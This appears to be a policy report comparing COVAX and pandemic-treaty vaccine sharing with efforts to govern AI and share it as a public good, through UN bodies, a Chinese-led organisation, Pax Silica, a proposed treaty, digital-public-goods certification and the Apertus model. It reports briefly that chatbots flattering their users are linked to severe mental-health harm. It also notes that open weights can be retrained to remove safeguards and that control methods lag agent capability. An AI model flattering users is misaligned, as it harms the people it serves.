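COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses to 146 economies by the time it closed in December 2023, and its partners estimate that it helped prevent at least 2.7 million deaths. Gavi compares two-dose coverage of 57 per cent in the 92 poorer economies with a world average of 67 per cent. This comparison understates the gap, because the world average includes the 92, which have about half of the world's people. The other half must have averaged about 77 per cent. India, which made most of its own vaccine, also raises the figure for the 92.

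Rich countries had bought far more, and more aggressively, than COVAX's designers expected. India then halted exports during a deadly wave of infections in 2021, which cut off the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's most important supplier for poorer countries. Gavi also blames the delay on a lack of cash to sign early contracts, but Cooper and colleagues could not establish whether more cash would have brought the doses sooner.

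In 2022 the shortage turned into a surplus. According to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025), COVAX renegotiated its contracts to avoid waste, while a new partnership tried to help 34 countries where coverage was still below 10 per cent. Poor countries had already struggled with limited capacity to run vaccination campaigns, doses close to expiry and, in some places, weak demand, problems that more doses alone could not solve.

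### What a patent waiver could do

Countries that could not buy enough doses might have made their own. In October 2020 India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to suspend patents, trade secrets and some other rights in Covid-19 products for the length of the pandemic. More than 100 countries eventually supported the proposal. The European Union, Britain and Switzerland opposed it, arguing that patents encouraged the research behind the vaccines and that existing rules were flexible enough. In May 2021 the United States backed a waiver, but only for vaccines.

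Existing rules let a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows a local company to make a patented product without the owner's consent, as long as the owner is paid. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, this replaces a property rule with a liability rule. The waiver that India and South Africa wanted would have gone further and suspended the owner's right.

WTO members settled for much less in June 2022. For five years, their decision allowed developing countries to license patents on Covid-19 vaccines with fewer formalities and export as much of the output as they liked to one another. Patent owners kept their right to payment, and companies could keep their trade secrets. Members postponed a decision on tests and treatments and had still not agreed on one in 2024. Vaccines were already plentiful when members made the 2022 decision, and no country appears to have used it to make any.

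Whether an earlier waiver would have produced more vaccine depends on what was limiting production, and the best evidence comes from a few individual cases. Moderna announced in October 2020 that it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but it did not share its manufacturing methods, and no other company brought a copy to market in 2021. This does not prove that the missing methods, rather than patents, were the obstacle, because other companies also held relevant patents. In South Africa, a WHO-backed company, Afrigen, reproduced Moderna's vaccine without its help, but not until early 2022 and only in laboratory quantities. The Serum Institute, by contrast, had a licence and technical help from AstraZeneca and was already producing on an enormous scale in early 2021.

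These cases suggest that lack of know-how limited production more than patents did. It is harder to tell how much factory capacity mattered. WHO maintained that capacity went unused because companies did not share licences, technology and know-how, while manufacturers pointed to shortages of raw materials and trained staff. Both may be right about different factories. COVAX did little to spread production, since technology transfer was not a focus of its strategy. Patents matter more for pills than for vaccines because competent chemists can often copy pills without the inventor's help, so leaving treatments out of the WTO decision was a bigger concession than it may seem.

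### Samples in exchange for products

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, tries to secure a supply of vaccines, tests and treatments before the next emergency. Countries that find a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences. In a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO as it produces them, with at least half of that donated and the rest sold at affordable prices ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Distribution would depend on health risk and need, which avoids the flaw in COVAX's first allocation rule.

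Health workers had given more than 9.4 billion doses worldwide by mid-January 2022, according to *Covax delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose*. If every manufacturer in the world had taken part, a 20 per cent share would have come to roughly 1.9 billion doses, close to COVAX's missed target. The donated half alone would nearly have matched what COVAX delivered. The doses would also have arrived steadily through 2021, because manufacturers would have set them aside as they produced them.

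The agreement does less about the other causes of the shortage. Governments recognise that emergency trade measures should be temporary and proportionate, and they should avoid excessive stockpiles, but nothing in it clearly forbids another export halt like India's. Technology transfer happens only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), negotiators argued over this clause until the end because some governments wanted stronger obligations. The BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* explains that countries with large drug industries feared compulsory transfers would undermine research.

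Little in the agreement would restrain a powerful country. WHO gets no authority over national laws or policies, the mechanism for encouraging compliance must be "non-punitive", and after two years a member can give one year's notice of withdrawal. The United States took no part in the final negotiations, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

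None of this is in force, because governments left the details of the exchange to an annex and cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. No country has been able to ratify the agreement, which needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The Assembly was due to consider the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks instead, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO). Nine rounds of talks had not settled it by mid-November, although the negotiators reported substantial progress and planned three more rounds for early 2027 (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). The new target is the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

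The main dispute is over what manufacturers must promise before they get access to samples and data. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would keep control of both, and a manufacturer would first have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Most developing-country groups want standard binding contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU's chief negotiator objects to this "transactional approach". The agreement already mentions binding contracts, but it leaves the annex to define a "participating manufacturer", so a company might be able to use the data without joining the system.

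The order of events matters because a genetic sequence is as easy to copy as a file of model weights. Once a laboratory posts it online, manufacturers can use it without promising anything, and the country that found the pathogen loses most of its bargaining power. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having lawful, traceable access to it. The annex has to provide for both tracing and open exchange, although strict tracing could slow the exchange that lets scientists respond quickly to an outbreak.

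### Sharing AI is riskier than sharing vaccines

Governments that declared AI a global public good would face the same problem as COVAX unless they also secured a supply. COVAX began without cash reserves, factories or priority access to any manufacturer's output, and expressions of solidarity did not make up for that. A scheme to share AI would need contracts for computing capacity before a shortage, preferably with suppliers in several countries. Advanced chips are as exposed to export bans as India's vaccine was, because one Taiwanese company makes most of them and the United States restricts their export.

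An AI shortage could also last longer than the vaccine shortage did. Most people needed only a few doses, so vaccine makers caught up with demand in little more than a year. Demand for compute has no comparable limit, because a company with twice as many chips can train a larger model or run twice as many agents. Poor countries that relied on leftover capacity might wait indefinitely.

The evidence on vaccine patents applies only partly to AI. Developers protect their weights mainly by keeping them secret, so a patent waiver would not give anyone access to them. But handing over the weights would transfer a capability much more completely than waiving a patent or sharing a vaccine recipe. The weights contain most of what the developer learned in training, and skilled staff with enough chips can run the model without the developer's help, as users of open models already do.

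The case for sharing vaccines does not extend to every AI model. A country that vaccinates its people with a safe vaccine usually makes its neighbours safer too, but a powerful model that helps its scientists cure a disease may also help someone else create one. Saksena's preference for the language of rights over that of market failure supports sending doses to everyone, but it cannot settle who should hold the weights of the most dangerous models. Developers could instead keep the weights and give others access through their own servers, which is closer to sharing doses than sharing the recipe. They could then refuse dangerous requests, though users would depend on the developer and its government much as COVAX depended on India.

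Pathogen samples are a closer parallel to dangerous AI model weights than vaccines are. Scientists need the samples to develop treatments, but an attacker could use them to make a weapon. The Pandemic Agreement therefore requires the exchange of samples to follow rules on laboratory safety, security and export control, and to include measures for tracing them. Nobody can account for every copy of a published file the way a laboratory can account for the vials in its freezer, so for weights most of these checks would have to come before release.

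## The United Nations forum and the Shanghai organisation for AI

A rule requiring developers to pass certain checks before releasing dangerous model weights would need a body to write it and a way to enforce it in every country. Since 2025, governments have set up two UN bodies on AI, along with a Chinese-led organisation in Shanghai and an American-led group concerned with chips and minerals. The founders of the UN bodies and the Shanghai organisation describe them as serving all humanity, while the American-led group openly serves its members. A Canadian think tank has proposed a treaty that would go further than any of them.

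| Body | Who takes part | The two leading AI powers | Duties on members |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | 40 experts, as individuals | The United States voted against appointing them | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | Any of the 193 UN members | Both may attend | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | China is the host; the United States is outside | Apparently light |
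| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | The United States leads; China is outside | None that bind |
| Framework Convention (proposed) | Eventually every state | It would need both | Binding protocols |

### Two recommendations out of seven

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the UN's AI Advisory Body in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries had joined all of them, partly because one was a statement by ministers of the G7, which has only seven member countries. A more informative figure is that 118 countries, about three-fifths of the UN's members and mostly poorer ones, had joined none.

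The advisory body's co-chairs summarised its seven recommendations in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*: a scientific panel, a policy forum, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office reporting to the Secretary-General. The body justified the panel partly in public-goods terms, arguing that pooling scientific knowledge once is more efficient than having each country assemble it alone. None of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and the body thought it "unrealistic to promise access" to computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to obtain. It aimed only to limit how far developing countries fall behind.

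In September 2024, governments agreed to create the proposed panel and forum as part of the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. On funding, they only asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. The forum became the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets for two days a year, although the advisory body had wanted two meetings a year.

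The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the founding resolution, confines both bodies to non-military AI. This limit made agreement easier, but it excludes military uses, where rival powers trust each other least. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The consensus did not extend to the choice of experts. More than 2,600 people applied, and an independent review narrowed them to 40, IT-Online reports. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members serve three-year terms as individuals, independently of governments, companies and the UN itself.

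Neither body can require a state or a company to do anything. The General Assembly could not have given them that power, because its own resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them. The UN can therefore bind either country only with that country's consent, which in practice means a treaty.

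### A panel that will not recommend

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a comprehensive one for 2027. According to the UN (2026), the central difficulty is that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may be too late to use it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

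*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, highlights several more specific findings. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. The panel documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It also attributed the gap between countries to their capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to whether their people can use it.

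The panel also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. This raises doubts about the panel's own timetable, because at that pace capacity would grow roughly three- to sixfold in the ten months between the first Dialogue and the second. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs in between, on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work, but an annual assessment will often describe systems that developers have already replaced.

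The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. This follows the panel's mandate, which the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the advisory body's models, uses the same formula. This approach has a clear advantage when two rival powers own nine-tenths of the largest machines, because either can accept a finding without accepting a rule. But it fits awkwardly with the panel's warning about waiting. If the evidence will come too late, someone has to decide how much risk to accept before it arrives, and the panel leaves that decision to governments that have not agreed on how to make it.

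Some researchers doubt the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues responded within days in Tech Policy Press with *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so the criticism did not come only from opponents of the UN's work. The open call and outside review are safeguards against governments simply sending their own officials, but they do less about experts' own interests, such as research grants or work for AI companies, which only detailed public disclosure can reveal.

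Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would depend on companies for information. In an off-the-record discussion of the summits, also reported by Tanner and colleagues, participants complained that outsiders see little of how leading developers manage risk internally, beyond what the companies choose to publish. A panel that cannot demand records would also have to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

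The panel's published report is nevertheless a public good in the strict sense, and even the American officials who opposed appointing the panel's members can read it. Free riding matters little here because the panel's work costs little, but it matters far more for the measures that the evidence might justify.

### Two days in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was the first real chance for governments of poorer countries to shape global AI governance. The meeting succeeded on representation, which had troubled the advisory body.

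Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's ambassador to the UN and one of the two co-chairs, said that the world must "start transforming artificial intelligence into a global public good". He hoped that Geneva would be AI's "San Francisco moment", after the city where countries signed the UN Charter in 1945. The word "transforming" implies that AI is not yet a global public good, which is true of closed weights and paid services. To change that, governments would have to pay or compel developers to publish their models, and then pay for the computing power that poorer users need. The Dialogue can do none of this. Tammsaar also asked for safety by design and human oversight, both of which could be undermined by publishing the most capable models.

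Organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

One explanation is free riding. Training and equipment go to particular countries, so a government has to ask for its share, but it would benefit from a safer world no matter who paid for it. A simpler explanation is that most governments have no major AI developer to regulate but do have schools and clinics without reliable internet access. We can't tell from the rankings which explanation is right, and they come from people who chose to write in, not from a survey. Still, they suggest that a body in which every government has an equal voice would spend its first money on capacity, even if scientists and campaigners wanted it spent on safety.

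The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. The day after the Dialogue closed, a separate UN-backed commission first met in the same city. It brings together heads of state, the leaders of UN agencies and senior figures from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Those companies control the chips and models that the Dialogue could only discuss, but the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

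The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN lists four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise, but countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection at every stage of an AI system's life.
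- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Almost every government could endorse these four points without changing its conduct, and none of them deals specifically with catastrophic risk. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, attributes this to including everyone, which gives the process its legitimacy but also makes substantive agreement harder. In Varian's terms, agreement by consensus is a weakest-link task, because the text can go only as far as the least willing government will accept.

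The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, under co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who are expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas. More than 500 of the submissions asked for the process to continue beyond the first session, but Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the panel has three years. The Dialogue may lapse after four days of meetings, which makes it much less permanent than the institution Crowcroft and Nakib wanted and similar to the conferences and panels they dismissed.

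### A treaty in instalments

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes a binding treaty, a step the UN has not taken. The treaty would aim for "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. Countries would first agree on goals, principles and a regular conference of the parties, then negotiate specific duties in separate protocols, so that a dispute over sharing income need not delay rules on safety.

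Governments have used this method before, with different results. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer contained few specific duties, but the Montreal Protocol set limits on the damaging gases two years later, and every country eventually joined. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and the American government expected the benefits to far exceed its costs. Splitting a treaty into parts can speed up negotiations but does not give a reluctant power a reason to join.

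Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest nine possible protocols. Three would share the benefits of AI, by widening access, using AI to produce public goods such as vaccines, and redistributing income. Others would deal with concentrated power, manipulation and military AI, the last of which the UN's new bodies may not touch. The most urgent protocol would cover threats to global public safety. Each country would promise not to allow an unacceptably dangerous system on its territory, to enforce common standards and to cooperate with inspections. The rules would depend on how much risk a system posed to the world:

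| Risk to the world | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Countries regulate the system as they choose |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until safety methods improve |

A council would make political decisions, a commission would give scientific advice, an agency would monitor compliance, and another mechanism would settle disputes. Unlike the Dialogue, the convention would have a body that must decide how much risk is too much. Scientists would then estimate how much risk a given system poses.

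That estimate is the weak point, because nobody can yet measure the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe with anything like the precision that the table requires. The thresholds also need care. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the parties adopted that figure for global catastrophes and licensed 50 AI systems that just met it. Over 20 years, assuming the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

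1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(50 × 20) ≈ 9.5%.

Few people would accept that. A reactor accident devastates a region at worst, so a limit for AI would have to be much stricter and cover all systems together as well as each one.

The plan allows a core group of countries to start, with universal membership as the goal. But a core group without the United States and China would govern only about a tenth of the computing power in the panel's figures, and neither country has shown much sign of accepting such duties. An American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government early access to their most powerful models. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, so even the second row of the table would require a change in American policy.

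One AI treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened to countries around the world in 2024. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that the convention could apply to the most advanced models, but that each country may decide how it applies to private companies, which build nearly all of these models.

### Shanghai's offer

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at an annual AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The conference released Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan presents this as a fact, whereas Tammsaar treated it as something the world still had to achieve. But Chinese companies, like American ones, sell access to AI and can turn customers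 away.

Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, nine days after the Geneva session ended. Guterres attended the ceremony. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI for the benefit of all humanity. *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), from China Economic Review, also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon as founders and describes the organisation as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system.

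Two weeks later, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to a report for the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The original 29 signatories and these eight make 37, so the total of 38 is consistent if the 29 did not include China.

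Official accounts are vague about how the organisation will make decisions. In another Xinhua report, *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, 孙 and 周 (2026) mention provisions on organs, decision-making and membership but don't explain who votes, how many votes a decision needs or who pays. The same questions divided governments over the seabed for a quarter of a century. The answers would show whether 37 smaller members could ever overrule their host.

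The organisation's first priority is capacity-building, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, encourage open-source projects, support the UN and promote what China considers a fairer system of global governance. Nobody has announced a role for it in licensing or inspecting dangerous models, and 孙 and 周 report that joining will put no "unnecessary" limits on a country's own AI development. This agenda matches what governments put first in the UN's consultations, which probably helps to explain the number of signatories.

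So far the organisation itself has supplied little. In early November a Chinese planning official said that work to bring it into operation was still under way (*China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026)). The most concrete promise was President Xi's, that China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. If about 130 countries shared them equally, each would get seven or eight places a year. The places are useful, but they are private goods and do not make AI a public good.

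Tanner and colleagues report that participants in the Brookings discussion saw the launch more as an exercise in appearances than as a clear commitment. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed. Three more African countries signed a week after the discussion, which weakens the point about Africa. The participants also suggested that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. If so, non-members can download China's most valuable contribution as freely as members can, and a country gives up nothing by staying out.

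The organisation could not bind the United States, which has not joined. It is also unlikely to restrain China, which proposed it, hosts it and has by far the largest AI industry among its known members. A poor country might still gain from membership, because China has a diplomatic reason to keep its partners satisfied. The seabed rules likewise benefited Nauru by giving it something to offer a mining company.

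### An openly selective club

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 and does not present it as a group for all countries. Its members cooperate under a non-binding declaration to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and critical minerals. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. Taiwan, the main maker of advanced chips, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

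This arrangement suits the goods involved better than a universal one would. Chips and minerals are private goods that members can trade under contract, and a reliable supply route is closer to a club good. The first project is a system for certifying shipments so that they pass through customs faster, starting with Panama's ports. The State Department expects to award three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, for a total of at most $150 million. That is small compared with the cost of a single large data centre, but both the sum and the government providing it are identified.

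Some participants in the Brookings discussion asked what the initiative had to offer, since it had no public framework or plan. After the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted assurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, which a non-binding declaration does not give them. Pax Silica may make it harder for China to obtain certain technologies, but it places no duty on China and hardly any on the United States.

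Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. For a country without a leading AI company, belonging to both is sensible insurance, much as COVAX's richer members also bought vaccines directly. It may also bring better terms from each side. But this competition encourages Washington and Beijing to offer chips, training and models without giving them a reason to accept limits on what their own developers build. Participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two countries first cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when someone misuses an open model.

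## Certifying AI systems as digital public goods

A country that wants its own AI can download an open model without waiting for the United States and China to cooperate. Governments promised in the Global Digital Compact to develop and share such models. But a health ministry can download a model without knowing whether it is lawful, safe or useful.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance tries to answer that question by certifying products. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank, iSPIRT, started it in 2019. In November 2026 the alliance had 60 members and listed 259 certified products. Kazakhstan, which had already joined both Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, became a member that month.

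The Alliance defines a *digital* public good more narrowly than economists define a public good. A digital public good must help to achieve the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and its developers must design it to do no harm. Malware that anyone can copy is a public good in the textbook sense, but it does not meet these requirements.

### Nine requirements and a one-year certificate

The standard has nine requirements. Five concern openness: an approved open licence, the ability to work without closed components, good documentation, a way to export non-personal data, and use of open standards. Three concern responsibility: clear ownership, compliance with privacy and other laws, and design that avoids harm. The ninth is relevance to the development goals.

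A developer applies to the Digital Public Goods Alliance with evidence, and the Alliance reviews it and adds successful products to a public registry. Certification lasts a year, after which the Alliance reassesses the product. According to the Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*, reviewers examine only the design of the core product, not how anyone uses it locally. A medical records program could therefore keep its certificate even if one ministry left its patients' files on an unprotected server. Applying is voluntary, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is losing the listing.

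This system works reasonably well for ordinary software. In a 2026 pilot study, the Digital Public Goods Alliance traced 18 certified programs to 244 deployments in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Five national identity systems built on MOSIP, one of these programs, hold about 168 million registrations. But nearly 40 per cent of the deployments were still pilots or under construction, and the Alliance warns that the number of deployments does not measure how much they help people.

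### Why AI strains the standard

Publishing the code of an ordinary program lets a competent programmer check and change it. An AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which result from its training data. Someone with only the weights can run and adjust the model, but cannot rebuild it or see its training data.

People therefore disagree about how much a developer must publish. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, issued a definition of open-source AI in 2024, and the Alliance adopted its own rules in 2025.

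| | Typical open-weight release | Open Source Initiative | Digital public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published, often with restrictions | Published | Published |
| Training code | Often withheld | Published | Published |
| Training data | Usually withheld | Described well enough to build a similar system | Published under an open licence |
| Evidence about harm | Up to the developer | Not required | Required |

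The Alliance's rule covers all the data used to train, validate and test a system (Mirón Torres, 2025, *AI systems as digital public goods*). According to Stinckwich and colleagues, the expert group behind Gimpel's *CoP AI Recommendations* would also have accepted samples, synthetic data or instructions for requesting access when a developer could not publish everything.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect tuberculosis using chest X-rays from 100,000 patients. Certification requires the hospital to publish its training data and comply with privacy law, but publishing the scans may break that law. The hospital could use only scans from patients who agreed to publication, though with fewer examples the model might miss more cases.

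Developers must explain how they tested for bias, security flaws and misuse, and how they addressed any problems they found. The Alliance encourages a more comprehensive risk assessment but does not require one. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, so the safety evidence may not apply to the version some people use. The expert group rejected licences that forbid harmful uses because they are hard to enforce and conflict with the open-source principle that anyone may use a product for any purpose.

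### What 37 survey answers can show

Stinckwich and colleagues studied these problems for the United Nations University and published their results in June 2026. They held a workshop with 25 experts, reviewed the literature, interviewed 21 people and surveyed 37. Respondents rated ten attributes of an AI digital public good from 1 to 5. Free access without third-party interference scored highest, at 4.70. Doing no harm and protecting privacy both scored 4.62, being open source scored 4.38, and being free of charge scored lowest, at 4.03.

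Respondents differed most clearly on cost. Those from countries less prepared for AI rated "free of charge" 4.46 on average, against 3.79 elsewhere. The averages imply that only 13 of the 37 respondents came from the less prepared countries. Calculated from the published standard deviations, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.03 to 1.3 points. This interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers recruited experts by email and through LinkedIn.

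The researchers also examined which ratings tended to rise and fall together. They found one cluster around openness and another around public benefit, and people who rated "open source" highly tended to rate public benefit slightly lower. These results are suggestive, but ten attributes make 45 pairs, so about two would pass the usual significance test by chance alone.

Of 20 interviewees who said whether AI needs its own definition of a digital public good, nine said yes, four said no and seven wanted to adapt the existing one. A sample this small is better for collecting arguments than for measuring opinion. Supporters of a separate definition pointed out that code alone does not determine how a model behaves. One opponent said that most people do not care which model they use as long as it works.

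Interviewees from developing countries generally wanted the UN to set basic rules that each country could adapt, while those from rich countries preferred to start with local experiments. Stinckwich and colleagues attribute this difference to bargaining power, since a government that relies on foreign models and cloud services has more need of an international standard it can cite.

The ten recommendations go well beyond certification. They include using the three-level Model Openness Framework to describe how open each system is, and allowing controlled access to sensitive data through bodies such as data trusts. Each system would come with a published list of who is responsible for updates, accidents and complaints. Governments and donors would pay for shared computing facilities, data in local languages and regional centres able to test AI, and would renew funding only after seeing evidence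 of results.

### Three AI systems so far

In a foreword to the study, the university's rector writes that "not a single AI system" has received formal recognition, whereas the summary says that very few meet the standard. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* has listed three AI systems among 243 products, about 1 per cent, so the rector's statement is out of date and may never have been right.

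The Alliance also launched a collection of digital public goods for AI in October 2026. It describes the first entries as data infrastructure, language datasets, safety tools, software for interpreting text and a platform for comparing models. These help people build or choose AI systems, but the collection offers little to a ministry looking for a finished one.

Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) defend the strict rule in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*. They use the same framework as Stinckwich and colleagues, but only systems at its most demanding level can qualify. They admit that this excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, but they prefer to develop better ways to govern such data before relaxing the rule. The Alliance is now reviewing the rule.

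A single threshold is simple enough for a procurement officer to understand, and it prevents a company from publishing only its model's weights and calling the result a public good. But the tuberculosis model might save more lives than a fully open system that nobody needs. A separate certificate for systems with controlled data would let the Alliance recognise such models without changing what the existing label means.

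Maintaining published data and software also costs money, which a certificate does not provide. In July 2026 the Alliance warned that AI companies' automated crawlers were raising the hosting bills of open projects, many of them run by volunteers, and giving nothing back. It published a guide to possible defences, from limits on download speed to taxes on data use. Stinckwich and colleagues describe a related risk from a 2026 economic model by Koren and colleagues. When AI agents choose and combine open-source packages, users no longer deal with the maintainers, who may then lose the attention and income they rely on.

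### Apertus, a publicly funded model

Switzerland's Apertus is an example of the open models that public money can produce. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The developers published the weights, the training code, intermediate versions and the tools for reconstructing the training data, and their licence allows commercial use. They trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages, and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling.

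Even Apertus might not clearly satisfy the Alliance's data rule. Much of its training text came from web pages that are still under copyright, and publishing a collection of pages under an open licence doesn't give the publisher the right to license each page. A strict reading of the rule could therefore exclude nearly every large language model, however open its developers were.

Swiss taxpayers paid most of the cost of Apertus, through the universities and the publicly owned Alps supercomputer. The developers estimated that training the larger model would take about 90 days on 4,096 advanced chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that is about $18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Stinckwich and colleagues say that training a single large model can cost $300 million to $400 million, so Apertus was cheap by comparison, and a rich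 country could easily afford it.

When Apertus was released, its developers reported that it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests and matched or beat some models for which only the weights were public. It has never matched the strongest commercial systems. The 2025 version lacks the extensive training in step-by-step reasoning that leading models of 2026 have had, and it is far weaker at difficult mathematics and programming. It suits translation, summaries and research better than work that needs a leading model.

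Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, offered Apertus to business customers from the start, and the nonprofit service Public AI made it available to people in other countries. It is hard to know how many organisations use Apertus, because anyone can download and run it without telling the developers. The Alliance has the same difficulty tracking ordinary open software.

Everyone gets the same licence, but the cost of using the model varies. Each weight normally takes two bytes, so the larger version needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, or at least two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting two at $2 an hour each would cost about $35,000 a year. The smaller version needs 16 gigabytes, or about 4 if heavily compressed, and can then run on a good laptop, but it makes more mistakes.

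A clinic would also need someone to install the model, connect it to patient records and check its answers. An official from a developing country told Stinckwich and colleagues that AI without Khmer would be useless to Cambodians. Training on 1,000 languages helps, but a language with little text online contributes little to the model, and a speaker still has to test the results. The Alliance therefore favours small, local models built for particular tasks, which cost less to run and are easier to check.

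### Weights that nobody can recall

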